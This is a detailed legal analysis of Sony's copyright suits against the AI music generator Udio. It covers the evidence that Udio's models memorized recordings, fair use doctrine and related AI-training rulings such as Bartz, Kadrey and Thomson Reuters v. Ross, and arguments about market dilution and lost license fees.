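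The recording that matched may also differ from the one Sony registered. When labels register a recording, they normally send the Copyright Office a copy, known as a deposit copy. In the first lawsuit, Udio demanded these copies to check what the registrations covered. The labels argued that both sides should instead use sworn statements and publicly available recordings, which the labels also supply to Audible Magic. The court ordered them to produce the deposit copies. When Universal asked the court to reconsider, Udio (2025) objected that the labels were trying to reargue a point they had lost. The two versions are probably the same for most songs, but a label might have registered an original and supplied a later remaster. Checking this for 30,117 recordings would be a lot of work.

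Udio has denied the matches, saying it doesn't know enough to confirm them, but hasn't specifically criticized them. According to Music Business Worldwide, Udio confirmed in its August 2026 answer that it works with Audible Magic too, both to watermark its songs and to stop users uploading music they don't own. Udio could still argue that the technology makes mistakes or that Sony used it badly, but it would struggle to argue that the technology doesn't work. It also has the files it would need to check Sony's results.

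### Do music models memorize recordings?

Fingerprinting the training data can't test Sony's claim that Udio's models have memorized the recordings on Sony's list, because it examines only the files. Sony cites no experiment to support this claim in its second complaint. Researchers have tested other music models for memorization, usually by trying to make them reproduce music from their training data.

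In *MusicLM* (2023), Andrea Agostinelli and colleagues at Google tested whether a model trained on 280,000 hours of music would reproduce its training clips. They gave it up to ten seconds of a clip and had it continue for five seconds, always choosing the most likely next code. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations exactly matched the codes for what came next in the real clip, and about 1% matched approximately. Because these codes capture broad features such as melody and rhythm, even an exact match could sound somewhat different from the original.

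If the same upper limit applied to Sony's list, at most about 60 of the 30,117 recordings would produce an exact continuation. Udio's models could produce them much more or less often, but the estimate suggests that the published evidence is far from supporting Sony's claim about the whole list.

In *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), Zach Evans and colleagues at Stability AI tested whether their model had memorized recordings that were repeated in its training data, since those are the most likely to be memorized. They found 5,566 such recordings and generated music from their descriptions, along with 586 descriptions from another collection. They then listened to the 50 results that software rated closest to the training data and found no memorization. This is reassuring about their model, but they had trained it on a licensed library of stock music, which wouldn't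 have included hundreds of copies and covers of the same Christmas song, and they prompted it only with text descriptions.

Lyrics seem to make a big difference to whether a music generator reproduces an existing song. In *Bob's Confetti* (2025), Jaechul Roh and colleagues replaced the words of well-known songs with similar-sounding nonsense, such as "Bob's confetti" for Eminem's "mom's spaghetti". Suno and an openly available model called YuE still produced songs with melodies and rhythms much like the originals. This suggests that the sound of the words can lead a model to reproduce the tune, even if an ordinary description of the song wouldn't. The experiment makes the results of the labels' 2024 tests of Udio more believable, since they had supplied lyrics too.

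These results fit a model that has memorized parts of some famous songs and very little of most others. That would explain the Mariah Carey tracks, but it doesn't show that Udio memorized all 30,117 recordings. "Overfitting" is also a poor description of the whole model, because an overfitted model does badly at anything outside its training data, and Udio's can evidently produce new songs. A model can do that well and still have memorized a few examples that appeared very often in its training data.

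The experiments with lyrics also concern melody and rhythm more than the sounds on a recording, which affects how much legal weight their outputs carry. A better test of Sony's claim would give Udio's models the opening seconds of recordings on the list and of similar songs released after training ended. If the models continued the listed recordings much more accurately, and fingerprinting matched the results to the originals, Sony would have direct evidence of memorization. Without the later songs for comparison, it would be hard to tell memorization from a good guess, because a lot of pop music is predictable.

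### The size of the training data

Sony's May 2026 request to expand the first lawsuit included the total number of audio files in Udio's training data. Sony blacked out the number in the public version because Udio had marked the information confidential, but reserved the right to object.

According to Sanchez, Sony says its experts derived the number by examining the data. On June 1, Udio asked the court to keep the number secret from competitors. Udio also didn't accept that it was right.

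Judge Hellerstein granted the request, then withdrew his order on June 3 and let both sides argue the point. Music In Africa's *US judge reopens debate over Udio AI training data* noted that this didn't make the number public.

Sony filed its objection on June 8. Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026) argues that the public has a strong right to see complaints and that a single total reveals nothing about how Udio built its models. Sony also considers the total relevant to fair use because it shows the scale of the copying.

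Udio's fear of competitors seems somewhat exaggerated. You can't tell from a count of files how long they are, how good they are or how Udio chose them. Suno, its closest rival, has said publicly that it trained on tens of millions of recordings. But an exact count might help a competitor decide how much music to collect, and the public can follow the dispute over Sony's 30,117 recordings without knowing the total.

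Udio didn't try to hide the names of the recordings Sony had found, or the fact that Sony had found them by inspecting the data. It had asked to keep secret the number of recordings Sony identified with Audible Magic, but it told Sony that this was a mistake and agreed to withdraw that part of its request.

The total was probably still secret when Sony filed the second lawsuit on July 20. Sony said in the filing that it was using only evidence already made public in the first case, and it referred to the "extraordinary volume" of Udio's data without giving a number.

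## Is training on recordings a transformative use?

No US court has decided whether training an AI model on music is a transformative use. In cases about text, two trial judges have ruled that training is transformative, while a third ruled that it is not and an appeals court agreed with him. The answer could settle most of both Sony lawsuits, because Udio admits copying recordings to train its models and argues that the law allows it.

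Fair use is a defense, so Udio has to prove it. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect on the work's market or value

Judges weigh the factors together rather than counting how many favor each side. The first and fourth usually matter most, and courts consider whether a use is "transformative" under the first. The Supreme Court adopted the term in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A use is transformative if it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, instead of just replacing the original.

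Sony and Udio mostly disagree about which of Udio's purposes counts. Udio's immediate purpose in copying recordings was to let a program measure patterns in them, which is not why people buy records. Its ultimate purpose was to sell a service that makes songs for people to listen to, which is much closer to what Sony does. Both descriptions are accurate, and courts have no simple rule for choosing between them.

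### Udio's argument from search engines and software

Udio starts from what the labels left out of their claims. They sued over copies that no listener ever heard, and said they weren't claiming that the generated songs infringed. Udio argues that US courts have always allowed copying of this kind, known as intermediate copying, when it happens inside a technical process and the finished product doesn't infringe. It cites five cases in which the defendant won:

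| Case | What the defendant copied | What it made |
|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) | Code from Sega's video games | Its own games for Sega's console |
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) | Images from across the web | An image search engine |
| *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) | Student essays | A plagiarism checker |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Millions of library books | A search engine for the text of books |
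| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | Part of the Java software | The Android phone system |

*Sega* is probably the most useful of these for Udio. Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's console without a license, and needed to know what a game had to contain to run on it. It copied the code of Sega's games, studied it, and wrote new games that used only what it had learned about compatibility. The appeals court held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to access the parts of the code that copyright doesn't protect.

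Udio can make the same argument about music. Nobody owns a genre, a drum pattern or a guitar tone. A model has to process whole recordings to learn how these things sound, and the songs it generates normally contain none of the original sounds. Accolade's games also competed with Sega's, so competing with Sony's songs shouldn't defeat Udio's fair use defense.

The weak point in this argument is that software is functional in a way that recordings hardly are. A rival may have to copy some code to make its product work with someone else's machine, and the judges in the software cases wanted to keep copyright from blocking that. People listen to a recording for its expression, which also makes it good training material. Ding, Udio's first chief executive, said the company could get high-quality outputs only by training on a large amount of high-quality music.

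The Google Books decision, *Authors Guild v. Google*, matters more in New York because it came from the Second Circuit. Google scanned entire books, let people search them, and showed short snippets around each result. The court found this highly transformative because the search engine gave people information about books without giving them a substitute for reading them. Even so, the court said the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". Udio's service doesn't provide information about Sony's recordings, so its case for fair use is weaker than Google's was.

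Udio also told the court in 2024 that no US court had ever ruled against intermediate copying, "not one single time" in 233 years. This was arguably too strong even then. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their research, although nobody suggested that the research itself infringed anything. Udio could reply that the scientists copied the articles to read them, while it copied recordings to train a model. But the claim is no longer true, because in February 2025 a court ruled against a company that had copied text to train an AI system.

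### Sony's argument from *Warhol*

Sony Music Entertainment relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. In 1984, the magazine *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of images from the photo. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them for a magazine cover for about $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing.

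The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photo by giving it a new meaning. The Court held 7–2 that this wasn't enough for the first factor. Goldsmith also licensed her photos to magazines that wanted a picture of Prince, so the foundation's use of the image had substantially the same purpose as hers. When two uses share a purpose and the second is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

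Sony says that Udio's case fits this rule because Udio's songs are meant to entertain people and move them emotionally, as Sony's recordings do. Ding has praised users whose Udio songs are on streaming services like Spotify. To argue that its tool helps people be creative, Udio told the court about "BBL Drizzy", a comedian's Udio song that the producer Metro Boomin sampled and Drake rapped over. Sony cites the same song as proof that Udio's outputs end up in the same market as ordinary records.

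Sony also argues that Udio's models have no function except to produce audio that competes with the recordings. This argument is stronger against Udio, whose service makes songs, than it would be against a chatbot developer, because people use chatbots to write code, summarize documents and do many other things that don't compete with any novels used to train them.

But *Warhol* doesn't settle the matter. Goldsmith's portrait was still recognizable in Warhol's picture, so the magazine that paid the foundation was getting some of her expression. A typical Udio song contains no part of a Sony recording. The Court also ruled only on the one magazine license, not on whether Warhol had infringed by making the images. Udio can argue that the use at issue here is the training, and that people who listen to its songs aren't listening to Sony's recordings.

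If it were enough that both products entertain the same people, Accolade should have lost too. The Supreme Court discussed *Google v. Oracle* in *Warhol* without casting doubt on it, even though Android competed in a market where Java was already in use. Sony therefore needs to explain why copying to make a competing song is worse than copying to make a competing game. Its best answer is probably that Udio lacks Accolade's justification. Accolade had to look at Sega's code to make its games compatible, whereas Udio could have bought licenses, as Meta did for MusicGen.

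Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, makes a similar argument in a brief supporting writers and publishers who are suing OpenAI in the same New York court. It argues that *Warhol* undermines the fair use decisions AI companies rely on, and that the search engine and software cases are different anyway. These arguments would cover nearly every case on Udio's list.

Sony seems to have a slightly better argument on the first factor. Sony's and Udio's products are more alike than those in the search engine cases, and the need to copy is less clear than in the software cases. But a judge who treats training as a separate use could easily side with Udio.

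### What section 114(b) does for Udio

Udio's argument works only if its outputs are lawful. It relies for this on section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, which lets anyone imitate a recording. Under that section, the rights of a recording's owner don't extend to a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". Fixation means capturing sounds in a lasting form, such as a tape or an audio file.

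For most of Udio's songs, this is a strong defense. The model generates new audio, and section 114(b) doesn't require the imitator to be human. The rule should also cover imitations of recordings made before the 1972 cutoff, because the 2018 act gave their owners only the kinds of rights that owners of later recordings have.

Sony could still argue that Udio's sounds aren't "independent", since the model learned to make them from copies of the originals. Congress was thinking about musicians who hear a record and then play something like it. But a human imitator also learns from the original, and the rule is about whose sounds are on the new recording, so the argument seems hard to win for an ordinary output.

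A memorized passage would be different, because the owner of a recording controls copies that "directly or indirectly" recapture its actual sounds. If a model reproduced a few seconds of a Sony track closely enough, a court might decide that the output had indirectly recaptured its sounds. Appeals courts disagree about very short samples. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the Sixth Circuit relied partly on the word "entirely" in the statute to hold that even a tiny sample needs a license. The Ninth Circuit rejected that view in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), a case about a horn sound lasting less than a quarter of a second in Madonna's "Vogue".

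Section 114(b) helps Udio much less with the copies it made for training. An audio file that Udio downloaded from YouTube contains the recording's actual sounds, not an imitation of them, so making that copy falls within the owner's rights. Sony could accept that nobody owns a musical style and still object to the download, although Udio wrote in 2024 that the premise of the labels' case was that styles are "somehow proprietary".

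The rule can therefore help Udio only indirectly, as part of its fair use defense. Congress chose to let people imitate recordings, so Udio can argue that it copied the recordings for a purpose Congress wanted to permit. Sony can reply that Congress let people imitate a recording but not make an unlicensed copy of it first. A band that records a soundalike still has to obtain the original lawfully.

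Sony's complaint quotes Sanchez's remark that more than 90% of users ask for the style of a favorite artist or song as evidence that Udio knows what its customers want. The remark supports Sony's argument about purpose, since someone who asks for a song like a favorite record probably wants to listen to it for the same reasons. But it is less damaging than it looks, because section 114(b) leaves style free to imitate. The remark also describes only what people request, and Udio says it has filters that block prompts containing existing lyrics and outputs that sound too much like a particular artist's voice.

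### The nature of the recordings and the amount copied

The second fair use factor favors Sony, because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones and Sony's recordings are creative. But this factor rarely changes the result, as the Second Circuit noted in the Google Books case, where it ruled for Google without putting much weight on the kinds of books involved.

The third factor is harder to predict. Sony Music Entertainment points out that Udio copied every recording in full, which normally counts against a defendant. But courts also ask whether the defendant took more than it needed for its purpose. Google won after copying whole books because a search engine that covered half of each book wouldn't work properly.

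Sony may have unintentionally helped Udio by alleging that its own recordings are so popular that they "had to be included" in the training data for Udio's models to succeed. Sony wants to show that Udio built its business on Sony's music. But if the models needed these recordings, Udio can argue that it took no more than necessary. Sony also quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of Udio's main investors, which told the Copyright Office in 2023 that generative AI is practical only if developers can train on an "almost unimaginably large amount of content".

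Judges may also look at how much of the original reaches the public. In the 2025 trial ruling against the legal research company Ross Intelligence, the judge decided the third fair use factor in Ross's favor because none of the copied text appeared in what users saw, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Udio could make the same argument about nearly all its songs. That argument would be weaker for any output that reproduced part of a recording, although the published research suggests that such outputs are rare.

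Ross won on the second and third factors and still lost the case. So the third factor can probably add only some support to Udio's defense, and only if that defense already succeeds on the first and fourth.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the permanent library

The best-known ruling for AI developers is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, from June 2025. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of dollars' worth of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files from both sources in what the judge called a central library and chose books from it for training.

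Judge William Alsup, in the federal court in San Francisco, considered these uses separately. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair, comparing the models to an aspiring writer who studies existing books to create something different. He also held that Anthropic could scan the books it had bought, because it had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one.

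Anthropic had also used pirated downloads to build a library that it could have paid for, and it kept some of the books even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup treated this as a use separate from training, and not a transformative one. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), a generally approving article, summed up the decision in its headline as fair use for training and "not so much" for building pirate libraries.

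Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, writes that Alsup denied Anthropic summary judgment on the pirated copies in its library, which left its liability for them to be decided at trial. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, so no appeals court reviewed either half of the decision.

Udio wants a New York judge to adopt the first half. Like Sony, the plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't allege that the model's outputs infringed their works, and Alsup said it would have been a different case if they had. But his comparison of the model to a reader fits Udio less well. Anthropic sells a general assistant, and few of its customers want a replacement for a particular author's book. By Sanchez's own account, most of Udio's users have a favorite artist or song in mind.

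Sony would like to use the second half of the *Bartz* ruling. Its second complaint calls Udio's stored recordings a "central library" and a "durable, reusable asset" rather than a leftover from one round of training. "Central library" is Alsup's phrase, though Sony doesn't name *Bartz* there, presumably to avoid drawing attention to a ruling that training is fair use. Even if a judge excused the copies that Udio used for training, Sony could still argue that Udio had no excuse for keeping and reusing them.

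*Texaco* helps Sony here and, unlike *Bartz*, binds the trial judges in New York. The court examined the copying of one scientist, who had photocopied eight articles mainly to keep in his files for later. It held that building a personal archive this way wasn't transformative.

Sony's claim has some weaknesses, though. Alsup let Anthropic keep the scans of books it had bought, so he objected to where the library's files came from, not how long Anthropic kept them. Google also kept its scans, and the Second Circuit still found fair use, although a search engine needs its database to work, while a finished music model can generate songs without the recordings.

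Udio can also argue that YouTube is nothing like a pirate site, because Sony itself puts many of its recordings there for anyone to hear for free. Sony answers that YouTube has permission to stream the music, but Udio had no permission to download it. Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify taking pirated copies of works it could have bought, even if it used them for training right away and then deleted them. If a New York judge agreed and treated the YouTube downloads the same way, Sony would only need to show how Udio got the files, not that Udio has a permanent library. That approach seems more promising for Sony, because it has little evidence of how Udio uses the stored recordings.

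### Rulings since *Bartz*

Only a handful of US decisions have dealt directly with fair use in AI training. These are the ones reported by early November 2026:

| Decision | Date | What the company trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, trial court | February 11, 2025 | A legal search engine | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | June 23, 2025 | The Claude models | Training fair, pirated library not |
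| *Kadrey v. Meta* | June 25, 2025 | The Llama models | Fair use on the evidence presented |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, appeal | September 29, 2026 | A legal search engine | Not fair use |

In *Kadrey*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training on books highly transformative, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). But he was much more worried than Alsup about market harm.

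The *Ross* case is older but now carries more authority. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. To build a rival service, Ross bought about 25,000 memos of legal questions and answers from a contractor and used them to train its search engine. The contractor had based many of the memos on the headnotes. Users who typed in a question got passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never saw a headnote.

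Udio makes almost exactly the same argument as Ross, that the copying was hidden and the product infringed nothing. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's argument in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* notes that no US court had previously reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. Bibas found that Ross wanted the headnotes for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters. He also held that the software cases didn't apply, because those defendants had to copy code to get at its functional parts and Ross had no comparable need.

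In September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed that Ross's use wasn't fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose". Sony could make much the same argument about Udio.

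The Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was the first decision by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that companies like Udio should take it as a warning. But the judges expressly said that they weren't deciding a case about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Unlike Ross's search engine, which found existing text, Udio's models make something new, which is at least a start on showing that the use has a different character. A judge in New York can also choose whether to follow the ruling, because the Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

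The decision may not be final. Ross has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the panel for its handling of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect an expression when there are only a few ways to state the idea behind it. This objection wouldn't help Udio much even if it succeeded, because merger might apply to a one-sentence summary of a legal rule but could hardly apply to a Beyoncé recording.

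The next important ruling could come from the court where Sony is suing. OpenAI has asked Judge Sidney Stein there for summary judgment in a group of cases that includes claims by writers and newspapers. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that supports OpenAI's position, describes the litigation as the most important chance yet to resolve the question. Stein's decision wouldn't bind Hellerstein, but a Second Circuit decision on appeal would.

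### The hearings over song lyrics

*Concord v. Anthropic*, the first of the music publishers' two lawsuits over lyrics, is the pending case with the most obvious connection to music. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the copyright in their lyrics, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs. Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling in April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), it argued that the lyrics were a small part of training data that included billions of other works, and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced.

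The publishers replied in August that Anthropic had undermined its own defense, because if it had no particular need for their lyrics, it had no good reason to copy them, as PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court made the same point about justification in *Warhol*. But an AI company that says it did need the works makes them sound valuable enough to pay for. Udio can realistically argue only that it needed the works, since it couldn't have built a music generator without music.

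At a daylong hearing on October 21, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defense. She said that "mash-up" lyrics generated by Claude might be fair use, and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments slippery and said she had an "overarching concern" that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of outputs were at issue, Law360 reported.

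News searches turn up no fair use ruling from Lee since then. Her November 4 order in the publishers' second lawsuit didn't resolve the fair use motions in the first. Judges often test arguments at hearings and later reject them, so neither hearing is strong evidence of who will win.

If Lee excuses mash-ups, Udio will quote her, because most of its songs could be called mash-ups of a style. But the publishers in her case can sue over a Claude output that repeats their words, while section 114(b) prevents Sony from suing over an imitation of its recordings. Much of Lee's decision may therefore concern the kind of output Sony can't sue over.

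### How German law divides the question

Germany has no general fair use rule, but its copyright act has an exception for text and data mining, which means using software to analyze works for patterns. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't reserved the right in machine-readable form. They must delete the copies once they no longer need them for the analysis. A German judge considering Sony's allegations would therefore have a specific rule about keeping the files, while an American judge has to weigh factors and compare cases.

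GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, tested the exception in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, and the court concluded that they were "reproducibly included in the models" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026), so it treated the model itself as containing copies. The court held that the exception didn't cover those copies because it allows copying to analyze a work, not to memorize it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs and rejected its argument that users were to blame. Anthropic is now making that argument in California.

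GEMA also sued Suno in the same court in January 2025. It alleged that Suno's service had produced songs very similar to hits including Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool". GEMA represents the people who wrote the songs, so it can object to a copied melody even if every sound in the output is new.

Sony would have more trouble using the Munich court's approach, because it would have to show that Udio's models contain its recordings and not just tunes that sound like them. It has offered less evidence for this than for any other part of its case. In New York, Sony can avoid this problem by suing over the copies Udio made before and during training, but it then has to beat a fair use defense that OpenAI didn't have in Munich.

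## Does Udio harm the market for Sony's recordings?

Sony hasn't yet identified a sale or a license that it lost to Udio. It argues that Udio harms its market by making songs that people can use in place of Sony recordings, by flooding the market with so much music that human recordings earn less, and by taking for free what other companies pay to license.

All three arguments concern the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the copying on the original work's market or value. In 1985, the Supreme Court called this the most important factor. In *Campbell*, the case about 2 Live Crew's parody, the Court said to consider what would happen if many people did what the defendant did, so Udio can't win just by showing that it is too small to hurt Sony. The harm also has to come from substitution, where people use the new work instead of the original, so sales lost because a savage parody puts people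 off the original don't count.

Udio pleads that Sony has "suffered no provable injury", as Music Business Worldwide reported in August. This defense can't defeat the copyright claims by itself, because an owner can collect statutory damages without proving a loss. It matters more for fair use, where Udio has the burden of proof. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit ruled against a website that gave readers free digital copies of books, even though the publishers had no data showing lost sales and the website's experts said no sales were lost. The court thought the harm was obvious, but it is less obvious here because Udio doesn't give users copies of Sony's recordings.

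### Songs that replace particular recordings

Sony Music Entertainment argues that companies that might have licensed its recordings could instead generate soundalikes "at virtually no cost". A film producer who wants a smoky jazz ballad, for example, could type a description into Udio rather than pay a label.

Udio can reply that section 114(b) would have let the producer hire session musicians to make a soundalike without Sony's permission. Sony could lose business because Udio makes imitation far cheaper, but Sony never had a right to stop soundalikes.

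Sony would have a stronger argument if Udio's models could reproduce its recordings. The best comparison is *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors sued Meta in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for training its Llama language models on their books. Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed for that purpose. Judge Vince Chhabria held that this was far too little to replace a book. He noted that the Second Circuit had found no significant harm from Google Books, even though it had shown users scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book.

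In the labels' 2024 tests, Udio produced tracks resembling Mariah Carey's music and three outputs resembling "My Girl" by The Temptations. *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age*, a Brooklyn Law School post by the law student Sam Woods, considers it a weak argument that such outputs directly substitute for the originals, because they copy at most a phrase of lyrics or a short stretch of melody. The Carey tracks allegedly followed far more of her melody than that. But the conclusion is probably right, since Sony is suing over recordings, not melodies, and few people who want to hear Carey at Christmas would type in her lyrics to get an imitation.

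### Why Meta won, and why the judge still endorsed market dilution

Sony's second argument is market dilution, the theory that large numbers of machine-made works harm the market for the originals even if none of them copies an original. *Kadrey* is the main ruling that supports this theory, although the authors in that case, who could have used it, lost.

The authors, most of them well-known novelists, complained that Meta had downloaded their books from pirate sites. Chhabria found that training Llama was highly transformative, so the authors could win only by decisively showing market harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce bits of their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training, but he called both arguments "clear losers".

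Chhabria thought the dilution argument was "potentially winning", but the authors hadn't mentioned it in their complaint or in their own request for summary judgment. Their evidence was a short discussion in an expert's report, which cited articles about AI-generated books appearing on Amazon. Meta's expert looked at sales shortly after it released Llama 3 and found no discernible effect on the authors' books. Because the authors offered only speculation against that evidence, Chhabria ruled for Meta. He stressed that his decision covered only these thirteen authors and didn't make Meta's training lawful in general.

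Even so, he explained over several pages why dilution should count. He reasoned that if someone buys a romance novel written by a machine instead of one written by a person, the machine's novel has replaced the person's, even if it copied nothing. Courts have rarely had to worry about this because one similar book does little damage to another, but an AI model can produce millions of them. He didn't expect this to hurt Agatha Christie much, since her readers specifically want her books, but he thought it might stop the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to keep writing.

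Meta argued that courts had accepted this kind of competition in *Sega v. Accolade* and other software cases. Chhabria replied that the games in those cases hadn't benefited from the creative expression in the copied code, whereas a language model writes better because of the expression in the books it was trained on. He therefore didn't consider its competition "legitimate" in the same sense. Sony quotes this passage in its second complaint and needs it because Udio's fair use argument relies heavily on *Sega*.

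Chhabria also listed what the authors would have had to show:

1. that Llama itself, and not just some AI model, could write such books or soon would
2. that those books competed with the authors' own
3. how much the competition reduced sales, and whether this was likely to get worse
4. how much worse it was than competition from a model trained without copyrighted books

### Could Sony prove dilution?

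Sony can easily show that Udio makes competing works, because Udio's service exists to make songs. The authors couldn't assume even that about a general chatbot. In a footnote, Chhabria added that training a model specifically to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general one, though probably still somewhat transformative. If so, Sony might not have to prove harm as decisively.

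Sony will find it harder to show that Udio's songs compete with the recordings on its list. Sony stresses how popular these recordings are, but Chhabria expected famous works to suffer least from this kind of competition. Beyoncé's listeners want her songs in particular, while someone who wants quiet piano music to study to may not care who made it. Sony would have a better dilution argument about obscure recordings and background music, but it probably chose relatively few of those for its list.

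Sony gives no figures for lost sales in its complaint. The appeals court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* had more concrete evidence. Judge Montgomery-Reeves noted that some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross, whose executives hoped it would be a substitute for Westlaw. Sony could look for similar evidence by surveying Udio's subscribers or asking its own licensing customers whether they now generate music instead.

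A study of sales like the one Meta commissioned would be tricky to design. Comparing recordings that Udio trained on with recordings it didn't could miss the harm from a flood of pop songs, which would hurt both groups. A better study would compare kinds of music that listeners readily replace, such as background music, with kinds they don't. Even then, harm to background music would be weak evidence of harm to Elvis Presley's recordings.

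The hardest part may be comparing Udio with a model trained differently. Udio now has licenses from Universal, Warner and others, so it could presumably keep generating songs without training on Sony's recordings. Meta's MusicGen, trained only on licensed music, generates songs too. If licensed models would produce a similar volume of songs, Sony can blame unlicensed copying only for the difference in harm. Sony's best evidence is Ding's remark that good outputs require good training music. *Campbell* also helps Sony, because under it a judge should consider what would happen if every developer trained without permission, not just what would happen if Udio left out the recordings on Sony's list.

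### The case against counting dilution

Two days before *Kadrey*, Judge William Alsup rejected the same theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he declined to count harm from "an explosion of competing works". He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless works. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* also criticizes the comparison, and adds that Alsup ruled well before the two sides had finished exchanging evidence.

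Chhabria is right that scale matters, but Alsup's view has a principled basis, because counting harm from lawful competitors against fair use would give copyright owners some control over genres and styles, which nobody owns. The problem is worse for sound recordings than for books, because section 114(b) allows others to imitate a recording's sound. Udio can argue that Sony is using the fourth factor to treat lawful imitation as a legal injury. Sony would again answer that a right to imitate a recording doesn't include a right to copy it.

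Opponents of the theory also worry about where it would lead outside AI. In a brief in the OpenAI litigation, the Authors Alliance, a group of writers that favors broad fair use, warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Kang (2026) quotes this warning in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* and counts 55 other outside groups and individuals who have weighed in. The R Street Institute sums up the objection in the subtitle of *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), "Competition Is Not Infringement". A ruling on dilution in the OpenAI litigation could influence both Udio lawsuits.

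The Copyright Office took the other side in its report on AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, shortly before the two California rulings. It concluded that the fourth factor covers dilution, including harm from outputs that share only a style with the works used for training, but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Judges can find this reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

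Judges in New York don't have to follow *Kadrey*. Chhabria's court is in California, and because Meta won, his discussion of dilution didn't determine the result. The Second Circuit hasn't decided whether dilution counts. If it does, Sony has a better case than the writers who sued Meta, because it pleaded the theory from the start of the second lawsuit and is suing a company whose product is music. Sony may still be unable to prove its losses.

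### Did Sony lose license fees?

Third, Sony argues that Udio took something other companies pay for. Udio has signed deals with Universal, Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin, the music companies Kobalt and Believe, and the National Music Publishers' Association. It admits that these deals include licensing terms. Sony argues that a company paying for such licenses can't credibly deny that a market for them exists.

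The usual objection to counting unpaid license fees as harm is that the reasoning is circular. Sony has lost a fee only if Udio needed permission to train on its recordings, which is the question the court is trying to answer. Every defendant in a fair use case has declined to pay for something, so if unpaid fees counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favor the copyright owner.

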